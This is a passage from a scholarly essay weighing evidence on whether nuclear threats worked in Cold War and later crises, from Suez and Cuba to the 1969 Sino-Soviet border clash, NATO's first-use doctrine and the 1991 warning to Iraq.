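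Memoirs can be unreliable evidence of nuclear threats, and the Korean claim is one example. Perkovich notes that Truman took credit for forcing Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear threat he never made. As the taboo against nuclear use grew stronger, former officials also had more reason to leave out threats they had made.

### Suez and Berlin

In late October 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalized the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union was crushing an uprising in Hungary and stayed out of the crisis until November 5. That day, Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin sent letters to London and Paris in which he demanded that they halt the attack and raised the prospect of rocket attacks on Britain and France. Britain agreed to a ceasefire the next day, which made the letters look very effective.

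But Britain was also losing its currency reserves in a run on the pound, and the United States refused to help until the fighting stopped. Downes and Glaser find that Prime Minister Anthony Eden and his colleagues were not especially worried by the Soviet threat. Historians using Soviet records confirm that the threat was a bluff.

Khrushchev tried in 1958 and again in 1961 to make the United States, Britain and France withdraw their troops from West Berlin. Downes and Glaser count more than twenty Soviet nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958 and about fifty in 1961 as signals supporting the demand, along with nuclear missiles stationed in East Germany. Most of the 1958 tests came before Khrushchev announced the demand that November, so Western governments had little reason to connect those tests with it.

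Khrushchev explicitly threatened only to retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first. Downes and Glaser still treat the crises as compellence because his plan would have made the West choose between giving up Berlin and starting a war to keep it. He planned to sign a treaty with East Germany and dare the West to force its way through to the city, but he never signed one. The leading histories offer little support for the argument that he instead won West Germany's decision not to build nuclear weapons.

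The three main views can all explain these failures. The Soviet Union had the weaker arsenal in both crises. It had little at stake over Suez, and in Berlin it was trying to change the status quo. Berlin still fits the coercionists' view somewhat poorly, because the side with fewer warheads started the crisis twice.

### Cuba, 1962

Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in secret because he thought they would be ready for use before the United States found them. Preble and Ruiz describe Soviet documents, declassified in 2022, which show that officers who surveyed the island realized its palm trees were too sparse to hide the missiles, and that their warning never reached him.

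On October 22 Kennedy announced the discovery and demanded that the Soviet Union promptly dismantle and remove the missiles. He imposed a naval blockade, and American forces prepared to invade Cuba. They raised their alert level to DEFCON 3 during his speech and to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level, on the night of October 24.

DEFCON 2 was the clearest nuclear signal of the crisis, but it came too late to cause the main concession. Downes and Glaser report that Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles on October 25, before news of the alert reached Moscow. They quote the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who say he had concluded that he could not keep the missiles without a war that would bring "defeat and devastation" to his country. He expected the Americans to invade Cuba and thought the fighting would inevitably turn nuclear. Khrushchev was responding more to the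 risk that a war would get out of control than to a threat of deliberate nuclear attack, which is close to what Schelling meant by brinkmanship.

The alert seems to have affected Khrushchev's terms. On October 25 he believed he had time to bargain. When he learned of DEFCON 2, he wrote to Kennedy asking only for a promise not to invade Cuba. After more time passed without an attack and war seemed less close, he sent a second letter that also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Few other cases offer such direct evidence that a nuclear signal influenced a leader.

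Kennedy was also looking for a way out. He told his advisers that any rational man would see the exchange of missiles as "a very fair trade." McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned that allies would lose faith in American protection if the United States appeared to trade away Turkey's defense. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to offer the trade privately to the Soviet ambassador, and insisted that nobody in his administration admit to it. He did not tell Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Bundy later wrote that the secrecy had misled people into thinking it was enough to stand firm.

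As Beardsley observed, who won depends on where one starts the story. The United States got what it had demanded in October, and Khrushchev retreated in public. In return he got an American promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the Jupiter missiles, which were obsolete and which Washington had already considered removing. In a note on a letter to Fidel Castro, Khrushchev claimed he had achieved his goal because he "wrung a statement from America" that it would not invade, but he had good reason to present it that way to an ally whose missiles he was taking away.

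Preble and Ruiz argue that American nuclear superiority was irrelevant, and their best evidence is two remarks by Kennedy. On October 16 he said that the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway." He later told Defense Secretary McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me." These remarks count against Kroenig's claim that superiority makes leaders more willing to run risks. But a compellent threat works by frightening its target, and the remarks don't show that American superiority failed to frighten Khrushchev. The evidence shows that Khrushchev dreaded nuclear war, but not whether he would have dreaded it less if the two arsenals had been equal.

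American officials later disagreed about the role of nuclear superiority. Treasury Secretary C. Douglas Dillon said it "made the Russians back off." Six others, including McNamara and Bundy, denied in 1982 that it had driven their decisions. Kroenig discounts their statement as partly an attack on President Reagan's arms buildup. Preble and Ruiz fairly object that he doesn't apply the same suspicion to Dillon, a Republican. But they wrongly say that Secretary of State Dean Rusk, like Dillon, did not know about the missile trade, when Rusk attended the small meeting that approved it.

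The danger was greater than Kennedy knew. He thought he was facing about two dozen missiles, but according to research cited by Preble and Ruiz, there were 158 Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba. About 80 of them were for cruise missiles that could have struck an American landing force. On October 27 the US Navy dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, refused his consent. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have accounted for this incident when deciding how much risk to take.

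### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In 1969 the Soviet Union used nuclear threats to make China reopen border talks that had broken down in 1964. China had started the fighting on March 2, when its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty. Mao meant the ambush as a warning against Soviet pressure, but Soviet leaders feared it was the start of a bigger attack. After a larger battle on March 15, Mao told his forces to stop fighting.

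*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) reconstructs what happened next, using Chinese and Russian sources that include memoirs and the work of historians with special access to archives. Moscow first tried to negotiate. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, telephoned Mao on March 21, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Two diplomatic notes proposing talks also failed. In late May China said it would negotiate only if Moscow first accepted that the existing border treaties were "unequal," which Moscow had refused to do in 1964.

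The Soviet Union was already making nuclear threats, but at first these were meant to deter further attacks. Radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the power of Soviet rockets, and Moscow then denied having threatened anyone. The National Security Archive (2001) published a collection of declassified American documents on the crisis. According to its notes on them, State Department analysts cited a nuclear threat in an "unofficial" Soviet broadcast that March. Because the broadcast was unofficial, the threat was easier to deny but also easier to ignore.

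The first compellent threat came in June, when Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. It failed. In July, four senior Chinese marshals reported that a major war was unlikely, and Mao agreed. Downes and Glaser think Mao did not believe the Soviets cared much about the border, and that Moscow weakened its threat by denying it.

Soviet pressure became much heavier in August. On August 13 Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers (28 according to Preble and Ruiz) in the western region of Xinjiang. Soviet officials also asked foreign communist parties how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. On August 18 a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department analyst the same question over lunch in Washington. On August 27 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters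 about the Soviet inquiries but left out the one to the United States.

Chinese leaders now took the danger seriously, and they began planning to evacuate cities and ordered a general mobilization in the border provinces. On September 11 Premier Zhou Enlai met Kosygin at Beijing airport and warned him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear sites as war. Sechser and Fuhrmann say China agreed at this meeting to hold border talks. Downes and Glaser disagree, because China had not yet dropped its condition about the treaties, and a week later Zhou was still writing of negotiations as only a possibility. China agreed to unconditional talks on October 7, and they opened on October 20.

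### Why China agreed to talk

Gerson mostly credits Moscow's inquiries and Helms's public disclosure of them. In this account, Beijing reasoned that Moscow would not discuss an attack with other governments unless it was seriously considering one. Preble and Ruiz add that if China needed confirmation from Washington, Soviet nuclear superiority can't have been enough on its own.

The dates don't fit this explanation well. China's first order for war preparations and Helms's briefing are both dated August 27, and Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington. The earliest newspaper reports that Gerson cites appeared on August 28. A Chinese statement had mentioned an article about Soviet soundings in June, so the inquiries were not entirely news. The August 13 ambush, which Gerson also calls a turning point for Mao, explains the first orders at least as well. Helms's disclosure may have mattered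 more in the weeks that followed.

The inquiries were also ambiguous. Davydov asked about an attack on nuclear sites, which would not necessarily involve nuclear weapons, and the CIA thought a conventional air strike was Moscow's most attractive military option. But Chinese leaders clearly feared a nuclear attack. In October Mao urged them not to gather in Beijing because "one atom bomb would kill many."

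Another explanation is that Mao wanted better relations with the United States. Hyun-Binn Cho, a political scientist, argues that a message from Nixon, passed on by Romanian diplomats, confirmed China's view that talks with Moscow would help improve relations with Washington. Downes and Glaser reply that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting don't mention the message. Cho also accepts that the second Soviet threat had an immediate effect. The prospect of better relations with Washington may have made talks more attractive, but it doesn't explain why China was preparing to evacuate its cities.

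The Soviet threat was a small but real success for nuclear compellence, because China dropped the condition about the treaties that it had insisted on in May. Preble and Ruiz argue that the Soviet Union gained almost nothing, since the talks produced no settlement for more than two decades. They are right that China gave up no territory, and Moscow even made most of the concessions once the talks began, but the threat was meant to restart the talks, not to decide their outcome.

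It may also have been a successful bluff. Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, but American officials couldn't tell at the time. Secretary of State William Rogers put the chance of a Soviet attack at well under fifty-fifty, while Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security advisor, thought the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly.

The crisis was most alarming after China had given in and agreed to talks. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in mid-October, convinced that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. On October 18 Defense Minister Lin Biao, acting without Mao's prior approval, ordered China's nuclear forces to prepare for launch, the only time China has put them on full alert. China had complied without trusting Moscow to hold off in return, and the threats that had led it to negotiate also made an accidental war more likely.

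### Vietnam in 1969 and Egypt in 1973

While China and the Soviet Union were preparing for their talks, Nixon was also attempting nuclear coercion. In July he had written to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" if there was no breakthrough toward peace by November 1. Ho rejected the demand. From October 13 to 30, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten Moscow into pressuring Hanoi. Some nuclear-armed B-52 bombers circled over the polar ice.

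Nixon wanted the Soviets, but not the American public, to notice the alert. Downes and Glaser explain that this kept the alert so limited that it looked like a bluff. Washington also never clearly connected it to Vietnam, so Moscow could have mistaken it for a warning about China. Perkovich finds no sign that it affected either the Soviet or the North Vietnamese government. The episode shows how easily a secret signal can fail, but it is a poor test of whether a clear threat would have worked.

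The American note to Egypt was even less clear. Near the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army, and President Anwar Sadat asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops. On October 24 Nixon refused and asked Sadat to consider what would happen to Egypt if "the two great nuclear countries" confronted each other there. The American nuclear alert that night was directed at Moscow.

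Sadat dropped the request, but the note probably had little influence on his decision. A nuclear war in Egypt would have required several further decisions by other governments, and by withdrawing the request Sadat gave up only one possible way of saving his army. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet official, later wrote that Sadat had dismissed the alert as "cheap blackmail," but Israelyan's account is secondhand.

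### What the successes have in common

The table gives the most likely reading of each case. "Selection" in the last column refers to Downes and Glaser's view that success depends on how the crisis arose.

| Case | Demand | What the target did | Likely effect of the nuclear threat | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Surrender | Surrendered | Significant, alongside the Soviet invasion | Coercionists and selection |
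| Korea, 1953 | Accept armistice terms | Signed the armistice | No good evidence of a threat | None |
| Suez, 1956 | Stop the attack on Egypt | Stopped | Little or none | Skeptics, though all three can explain it |
| Berlin, 1958 and 1961 | Withdraw Western troops | Refused | Failed | Skeptics, though all three can explain it |
| Cuba, 1962 | Remove the missiles | Removed them in return for concessions | Large, mainly through fear that an invasion would turn nuclear | Selection, with some support for the other two |
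| China, June 1969 | Return to border talks | Refused | Failed | Selection |
| China, August to October 1969 | Return to border talks | Agreed | Probably large | Selection |
| Vietnam, October 1969 | Help end the war on American terms | Did nothing visible | None visible | Barely a test |
| Egypt, 1973 | Drop the request for foreign troops | Dropped it | Little or none | Skeptics, weakly |

In the one remaining case on Downes and Glaser's list, India pressured Pakistan in 2001 and 2002 and won only superficial concessions, which Pakistan soon reversed.

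The two rows on China are the most useful for comparing the theories. The Soviet Union had an overwhelming nuclear advantage in both June and October, so the size of its arsenal can't explain why China changed course. Skeptics can point out that China conceded little, but they can't claim that the threats had no effect.

In all three successes, the target was already fighting the country that threatened it or expected to be soon. Japan was losing a war, Khrushchev expected an invasion of Cuba, and China had just lost dozens of soldiers in a border ambush. The nuclear threat made a conventional danger more frightening, so it is hard to say how much the threat achieved on its own. The Soviet Union and China, unlike Japan, could also comply without giving up anything vital, since Khrushchev got promises in return for withdrawing his missiles and China only had to agree to talks.

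These conditions do not reliably lead to success. The June threat to China also followed deadly fighting and was made for the same small concession, yet it failed. The threatener had the larger arsenal in all three successes, but the United States was also far stronger in nuclear weapons than Egypt or North Vietnam.

### Which records could change the verdicts

Chinese archives could change these conclusions the most. Minutes of Mao's discussions between late August and October 7, 1969, might show whether he agreed to talks because he feared a nuclear strike, because of the border fighting, or to improve relations with Washington. If fear of a nuclear strike did not matter, Downes and Glaser would have no successful case in which the target could have left the crisis. The documents published by the National Security Archive reveal a good deal about American fears but are a poor substitute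 for Chinese records. Soviet leadership papers could show whether Moscow ever planned to attack.

For Cuba, the most useful find would be a precise record of when Khrushchev learned of each American alert, because the argument about his changing terms depends on the order of events over a few days. Chinese and Soviet messages from the spring of 1953 could revive the Korean case if they showed that an American nuclear threat had reached Beijing. Soviet military assessments from October 1969 might show what Moscow thought Nixon's alert was for, and Egyptian papers could replace Israelyan's secondhand account of Sadat.

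New documents are less likely to settle the argument over why Japan surrendered than the arguments over the other cases. Japan's leaders learned of the Soviet invasion and the bombing of Nagasaki on the same day, and even a complete record of their discussions might not show how much each event influenced them.

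## Whether NATO's threat of first use deterred a Soviet invasion

For about four decades, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with conventional forces. The Soviet Union never invaded. This is the best-known apparent success of a nuclear threat against non-nuclear conduct, but the threat deterred an invasion only if Moscow would otherwise have attacked.

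### Why NATO relied on nuclear weapons

When NATO formed in 1949, most Western military planners thought its conventional forces were greatly inferior to the Soviet bloc's, according to Gregory Pedlow's official history, *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*. Western estimates usually put Soviet strength at about 175 divisions. In February 1952 NATO's members set a goal of 96 divisions by 1954, with almost half ready to fight on the first day of a war. They soon found they could not afford it.

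The count of 175 Soviet divisions was misleading. In the early 1960s, Pentagon analysts under Robert McNamara found that many of the divisions were far below full strength, and that even a full one was much smaller than an American division. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that Stalin's army of the late 1940s was busy with occupation duties and still relied heavily on horses for transport. These corrections suggest that NATO adopted its nuclear strategy partly because it overestimated its opponent. They don't show that NATO could have stopped an invasion without nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union still had more tanks and an attacker can choose where to concentrate them.

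Nuclear weapons looked like a cheaper solution, although Matthew Ridgway, NATO's supreme commander, reported in 1953 that a nuclear war would require more troops because so many would be killed. In December 1954 NATO's ministers approved planning for nuclear use from the start of a major war, even if the Soviet Union used only conventional weapons. Governments kept the final decision on whether to use them.

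NATO's *Overall Strategic Concept for the Defense of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1957), known as MC 14/2, stated that NATO could not stop the Soviet Union from overrunning Europe without using nuclear weapons immediately, and so "we must be prepared to take the initiative in their use." Conventional forces could deal with a raid or a border incident. But if the Soviet Union widened or prolonged the fighting, NATO would use every weapon it had, because it had no concept of a limited war with the Soviets. Pedlow reports that the Dutch representative found this last statement too categorical but approved the document anyway.

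MC 14/2 was secret, so Moscow had to learn of the threat from speeches, military exercises and the weapons themselves. By the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. Many were artillery shells or warheads for short-range missiles, which NATO would probably have fired at targets in Germany.

### How escalation was supposed to work

The 1957 strategy became less credible as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then missiles that could reach American cities. It was also out of proportion to smaller challenges, such as a blocked road to West Berlin. The Kennedy administration pressed for more options, but France opposed the change. After France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, the other members adopted MC 14/3, which became known as flexible response, in December 1967. It lasted until 1991.

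NATO (1968) described three kinds of response. Direct defense meant trying to defeat an attack at the level the enemy had chosen. Deliberate escalation meant raising the intensity of the fighting so that the attacker would decide the risk was no longer worth it. General nuclear response meant massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, if required, cities. For deliberate escalation, NATO gave five examples:

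1. Widen the conventional war, perhaps by opening another front or attacking at sea.
2. Use nuclear weapons for defense and denial, such as nuclear mines that block an advance.
3. Set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration.
4. Strike selected targets to cut off the attacker's supplies and reinforcements.
5. Strike other selected military targets.

These options were meant to weaken the attacker's will by visibly raising the risk of general nuclear war, which is brinkmanship in Schelling's sense. They did not have to follow a fixed sequence or win the battle.

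This might be more believable than the 1957 threat because NATO could take the risk one step at a time. Suppose each of the five steps carried a 5 percent chance of setting off general nuclear war. The chance of getting through all five without general nuclear war would be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. A Soviet government planning an attack would have to consider a total risk of about 23 percent, but NATO would only have to accept 5 percent at a time. But NATO would be running the same risk, and if it was less willing than Moscow to continue, it might stop after the first step or two.

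NATO was deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons first. It said the decision would depend on the enemy's actions, the warning time and how well the conventional defense held. This vagueness made planning harder for Moscow and let allies who disagreed about when to use nuclear weapons accept the same document. Pedlow attributes the strategy's long life to this flexibility.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

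In June 1955 a NATO air exercise called Carte Blanche simulated the use of more than 300 nuclear weapons, most of them on German soil. An estimated 1.7 million Germans would have been killed and 3.5 million wounded, not counting the effects of fallout. West Germans learned from the exercise that defending their country with nuclear weapons might destroy it. Their government therefore had equally strong reasons to want a threat that would prevent war and to oppose carrying it out.

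French President Charles de Gaulle doubted the Americans for a different reason. He believed no American president would accept the loss of Chicago to defend Lyon. Pedlow writes that leaders all over Europe secretly feared he was right.

NATO's threat could have deterred a Soviet invasion even if the American president would probably have refused to sacrifice an American city to defend a European one. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar 2006) models an attacker that does not know whether the defender will fight for its ally. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 units if the defender stood aside, lose 990 in a nuclear war, and gain or lose nothing by not attacking. It should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the defender will fight is above 1 percent.

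Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, similarly thought that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took a 95 percent chance. Both arguments assume that Soviet leaders would weigh the risk this way and didn't want Western Europe badly enough to gamble.

McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, did more than anyone to bring about flexible response, yet he had little faith in its nuclear steps. In 1962 he told allied ministers that NATO could no longer expect to use nuclear weapons first without suffering nuclear retaliation. Later that year, he reversed NATO's usual metaphor by saying that conventional forces had been the sword in the Cuban missile crisis and nuclear forces the shield.

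In a 1983 article in *Foreign Affairs*, McNamara revealed that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. If so, NATO's threat of first use may have been a bluff for much of the 1960s. The threat may still have deterred the Soviet Union, because neither president ever had to decide whether to carry it out and Soviet leaders didn't know about McNamara's advice. His account shows that a government can build thousands of weapons for a threat that its own defense secretary thinks it should never carry out.

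The year before, McNamara had joined McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan and Gerard Smith, all former senior American officials, in asking NATO to consider a policy of no first use. They argued that nobody had given a good reason to expect a nuclear war in Europe to stay limited, so the threat of first use was losing credibility and dividing the alliance. NATO would need stronger conventional forces to replace that threat.

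Four West Germans, Karl Kaiser, Georg Leber, Alois Mertes and Franz-Josef Schulze, replied in the same journal. They wanted to prevent any war in Europe, because even a conventional one could devastate Germany. They argued that if NATO renounced first use, Moscow could more easily calculate its losses from a conventional attack, and the United States would share less of Germany's risk. They also favored stronger conventional forces, but as a way to make early nuclear use less likely.

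The American argument is more persuasive about what would happen if a war began, while the German argument is more persuasive about how to prevent one, provided that Moscow was tempted to attack. NATO kept its first-use policy. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev pledged in June 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Western governments gave the pledge little weight.

### Whether Moscow wanted to invade

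Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, writes that scholars have not settled whether nuclear deterrence prevented a Soviet invasion. Moscow may never have intended to invade, or the prospect of another great war may have been enough to deter it.

NATO judged in 1957 that Soviet leaders would not deliberately start a general war as long as they expected nuclear retaliation. In 1968 it thought that even a limited attack was unlikely while the risk of escalation remained clear. In both cases NATO assumed that the deterrent was working, so its judgments can't show what Moscow would have done without it.

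Archives opened after the Cold War show that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, planned to fight a war in Europe by attacking. Under a 1964 plan, Czechoslovak troops would have advanced through southern Germany into France, supported by more than a hundred nuclear weapons, and reached the Lyon area in about nine days. But the plan assumed that NATO would start the war. Vojtech Mastny, a historian who studied these records, found no evidence of a plan for an unprovoked invasion and concluded that nuclear deterrence had been irrelevant to preventing one.

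His conclusion goes further than the evidence. Military staffs often assume that the enemy will attack first, and a well-deterred government might never order plans for an invasion it considered suicidal. Many of the records come from the Soviet Union's allies, and Moscow may not have told them its intentions. Most of the Soviet general staff's own papers remain closed. Still, nothing found in the archives supports the fear that Soviet leaders were waiting for an opportunity to invade, which is some evidence that they weren't.

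The political scientist John Mueller argued in the late 1980s that nuclear weapons had not been necessary for peace. In his account, the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in World War II, was fairly satisfied with the territory it controlled, and preferred to spread communism through subversion and revolution. Soviet leaders also remembered how much the United States could produce once it mobilized. Mueller granted that nuclear war would be worse than another world war, comparing them to jumps from a fiftieth-floor and a fifth-floor window, but argued that few people who value their lives would choose either.

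Robert Jervis replied that leaders often go to war because they expect to win quickly and with few losses, as Germany did against France in 1940. Nuclear weapons make such a victory much harder to expect, because even an army that wins every battle can't protect its own cities. The memory of 1945 also didn't stop Stalin from approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, when he thought the United States was unlikely to intervene. This suggests he would support an attack when the risk looked low, although sending an ally into Korea was much less dangerous than sending Soviet troops into Germany.

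European countries outside both alliances provide a rough comparison. The Soviet Union did not invade Yugoslavia, Austria, Finland or Sweden during the Cold War, although no nuclear power had formally promised to defend them. The European countries it did invade, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, were already in its own bloc. This fits Mueller's view that Moscow mainly wanted to keep what it had. The comparison is imperfect because an attack on one of the four could have drawn in NATO, which listed them all among the places where Soviet action would be of urgent concern.

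The evidence suggests that NATO's threat probably guarded against an attack that Moscow had little wish to make. The threat may still have made Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis, but so would the American troops in Germany and the prospect of a long war, so the absence of an invasion can't show how much the threat of *first* use added.

### The Taiwan Strait, 1954 and 1958

The United States made nuclear threats in the Taiwan Strait after the shooting had started. Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan's government just off the mainland, in September 1954, and Chinese troops captured a smaller island farther north in January 1955. That March, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet." China offered to negotiate in April, and the crisis faded. China began another heavy bombardment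 in August 1958, and the United States responded by sending nuclear-capable forces and escorting supply ships toward Quemoy. In October China cut its shelling to every other day. Taiwan kept Quemoy both times, but the nuclear threats may not be why. Chinese sources suggest that Mao was not planning to invade Taiwan in either crisis, and in 1958 the supply convoys had also made it unlikely that shelling alone would force Quemoy to surrender. The earlier threats also helped persuade China's leaders to start building their own bomb in 1955.

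### What the statistics show about protecting allies

Because the evidence from any one case is uncertain, researchers have compared many attempts to protect another state. *What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) covers 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which an attacker threatened a smaller state and a defender warned it off. Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender had the stronger forces nearby and close economic and political ties to the smaller state. Success was not systematically associated with having nuclear weapons, a formal alliance or greater overall military strength. Huth's later study of 58 cases, *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, also found that military capability mattered most when it could deny the attacker a quick victory.

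If these results apply to Europe, NATO's tanks and troops in Germany may have mattered more than its nuclear weapons. But Huth and Russett studied only cases in which the attacker made an overt threat, and the Soviet Union never openly threatened to invade West Germany. Their data can therefore include crises such as Berlin, but not the long peace that NATO's supporters regard as its main achievement.

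The finding about nuclear weapons also depends on the method. Huth (1990), in *The Extended Deterrent Value of Nuclear Weapons*, found that they do help a defender deter an attacker that has none. This is useful evidence about one-sided nuclear threats, but the Soviet Union had its own bomb from 1949.

Signorino and Tarar reanalyzed the 58 cases with a model in which the attacker's decision depends on what it expects the defender to do. They found that nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers and trade all affected whether deterrence succeeded. The model correctly predicted more than 96 percent of the attackers' decisions, but they had built it using the same few cases, which makes that accuracy less impressive. Like Huth and Russett, they also found that attackers were *more* likely to go ahead when the defender and the smaller state had an alliance.

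Fearon's selection argument would explain this, since alliances mostly deter before a crisis begins. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* also finds that alliances predict behavior better than earlier work suggested. It uses a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and counts compromise as a separate outcome.

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, used data from 1950 to 2000 to examine which states came under attack. Because the data include states nobody threatened, the study should be a better test of alliances than one limited to threatened states. Although they are better known as skeptics of nuclear compellence, they found that a formal alliance with a nuclear power was associated with a significantly lower risk of attack. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory provided no additional protection. In a summary for a general audience,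 *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), they report 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000 and say that alliances with nuclear powers deterred much better than ordinary ones.

This is the best statistical evidence that a nuclear power can protect its allies from attack, but it doesn't separate the effect of threatening first use from the effect of the large conventional forces that nuclear powers also tend to have. The result about deployments is less certain. Nuclear powers may have put weapons in the countries they considered most at risk, which would hide some of the benefit. And if an alliance already makes an attack very unlikely, deploying weapons can't reduce the risk much further.

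A bigger arsenal does not seem to have helped either. Suh, in *Nuclear balance and extended deterrence*, studied both superpowers' allies during the Cold War and found no evidence that they were targeted in military disputes less often when their protector had a larger nuclear advantage. This counts against Kroenig's claim that nuclear superiority helps protect allies.

### NATO's posture in 2026

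Neither NATO nor the United States has adopted a no-first-use policy. The latest Strategic Concept that NATO lists, from June 2022, calls the circumstances in which the alliance might have to use nuclear weapons extremely remote, but does not limit them to a nuclear attack. The United States now keeps a small fraction of its Cold War number of nuclear weapons in Europe. *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security* (Matlé and Rácz, 2026) notes that Germany still provides aircraft that can carry them under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement.

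European governments are also looking for protection that depends less on Washington. In July 2025 Britain and France announced that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both of them, and that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. Matlé and Rácz want Germany to support regular nuclear consultations with France, joint exercises and visits by French nuclear-capable aircraft. These measures would signal French commitment, but Fuhrmann and Sechser's results give little reason to expect the aircraft's location to matter much.

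Europe still has to decide how much conventional defense to buy. In 2022 Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that NATO's plan was to lose her country and liberate it later. The next year NATO committed itself to defending its territory from the start. Chyba suggests that the need for an immediately effective defense might encourage interest in battlefield nuclear weapons. Matlé and Rácz instead recommend conventional missiles that can reach targets deep inside Russia. They consider the need for these more urgent since the United States canceled its plan to station such missiles in Germany. Their proposal fits the statistical evidence on local forces better, and it would not depend on anyone believing that a president or prime minister would start a nuclear war over Estonia.

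## Iraq in 1991 and threats against chemical attack, sabotage and terrorism

NATO's nuclear threat was meant to deter an invasion of Western Europe. In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, the United States used a single veiled nuclear warning to try to deter three smaller acts. It told Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, not to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil fields or sponsor terrorism. Iraq burned the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks anyway, but it did not use its chemical or biological weapons. Scholars still disagree about whether the warning was the reason.

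### The warning

Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council had given it until January 15 to leave. On January 9 Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and presented a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam. Aziz refused to deliver it. An inaccurate version appeared in the news, so the White House published the real one on January 12, in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991). Saddam could have learned the letter's contents from that publication.

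Most of Bush's letter to Saddam was meant to compel Iraq to leave Kuwait. Four sentences were meant to deter other acts. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of the oil fields, and that he would hold Saddam directly responsible for terrorism against any member of the coalition. He warned that if Saddam ordered such acts, "You and your country will pay a terrible price." Bush didn't mention nuclear weapons in the letter.

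Baker was more specific in person. He told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans "would demand vengeance," and the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. He later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that such an attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation. Scott Sagan (2000) notes in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* that Iraq's minutes of the meeting closely match Baker's account. Baghdad therefore had a record of the spoken warning, regardless of what happened to the letter.

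Other officials were less disciplined. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, had privately proposed telling Baghdad outright that the United States would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. The administration didn't do so, but on January 30 Schwarzkopf told reporters that the rules of the campaign would probably change. Vice President Dan Quayle said he couldn't imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, then added that "you never rule options" out. When reporters asked Bush, he said he would leave the matter to "a very fuzzy interpretation."

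### Why Iraq held back its chemical weapons

If the letter deterred a chemical attack, its failure to prevent the oil fires needs explaining. One possible explanation is that Baker had tied the removal of the regime specifically to chemical and biological weapons. A devastating response to a gas attack was also more believable than the same response to burning oil wells. The fires show that covering three acts with one threat didn't make it equally convincing for all three, but they don't prove that it failed to deter the other two.

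Iraqi witnesses have said that fear of nuclear weapons was the decisive reason Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons. General Wafic al-Samarrai, who headed military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. In 1995, after UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had built biological warheads, Iraqi officials said that Bush's warning had kept them from using the warheads.

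Both accounts are suspect. Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspections, pointed out that it suited Saddam to appear as the victim of Western nuclear threats. Saddam also had to explain his restraint to his own commanders. An Arab diplomat remarked that Saddam looked better saying he had spared the Iraqi people a nuclear holocaust than saying he had feared for his own life.

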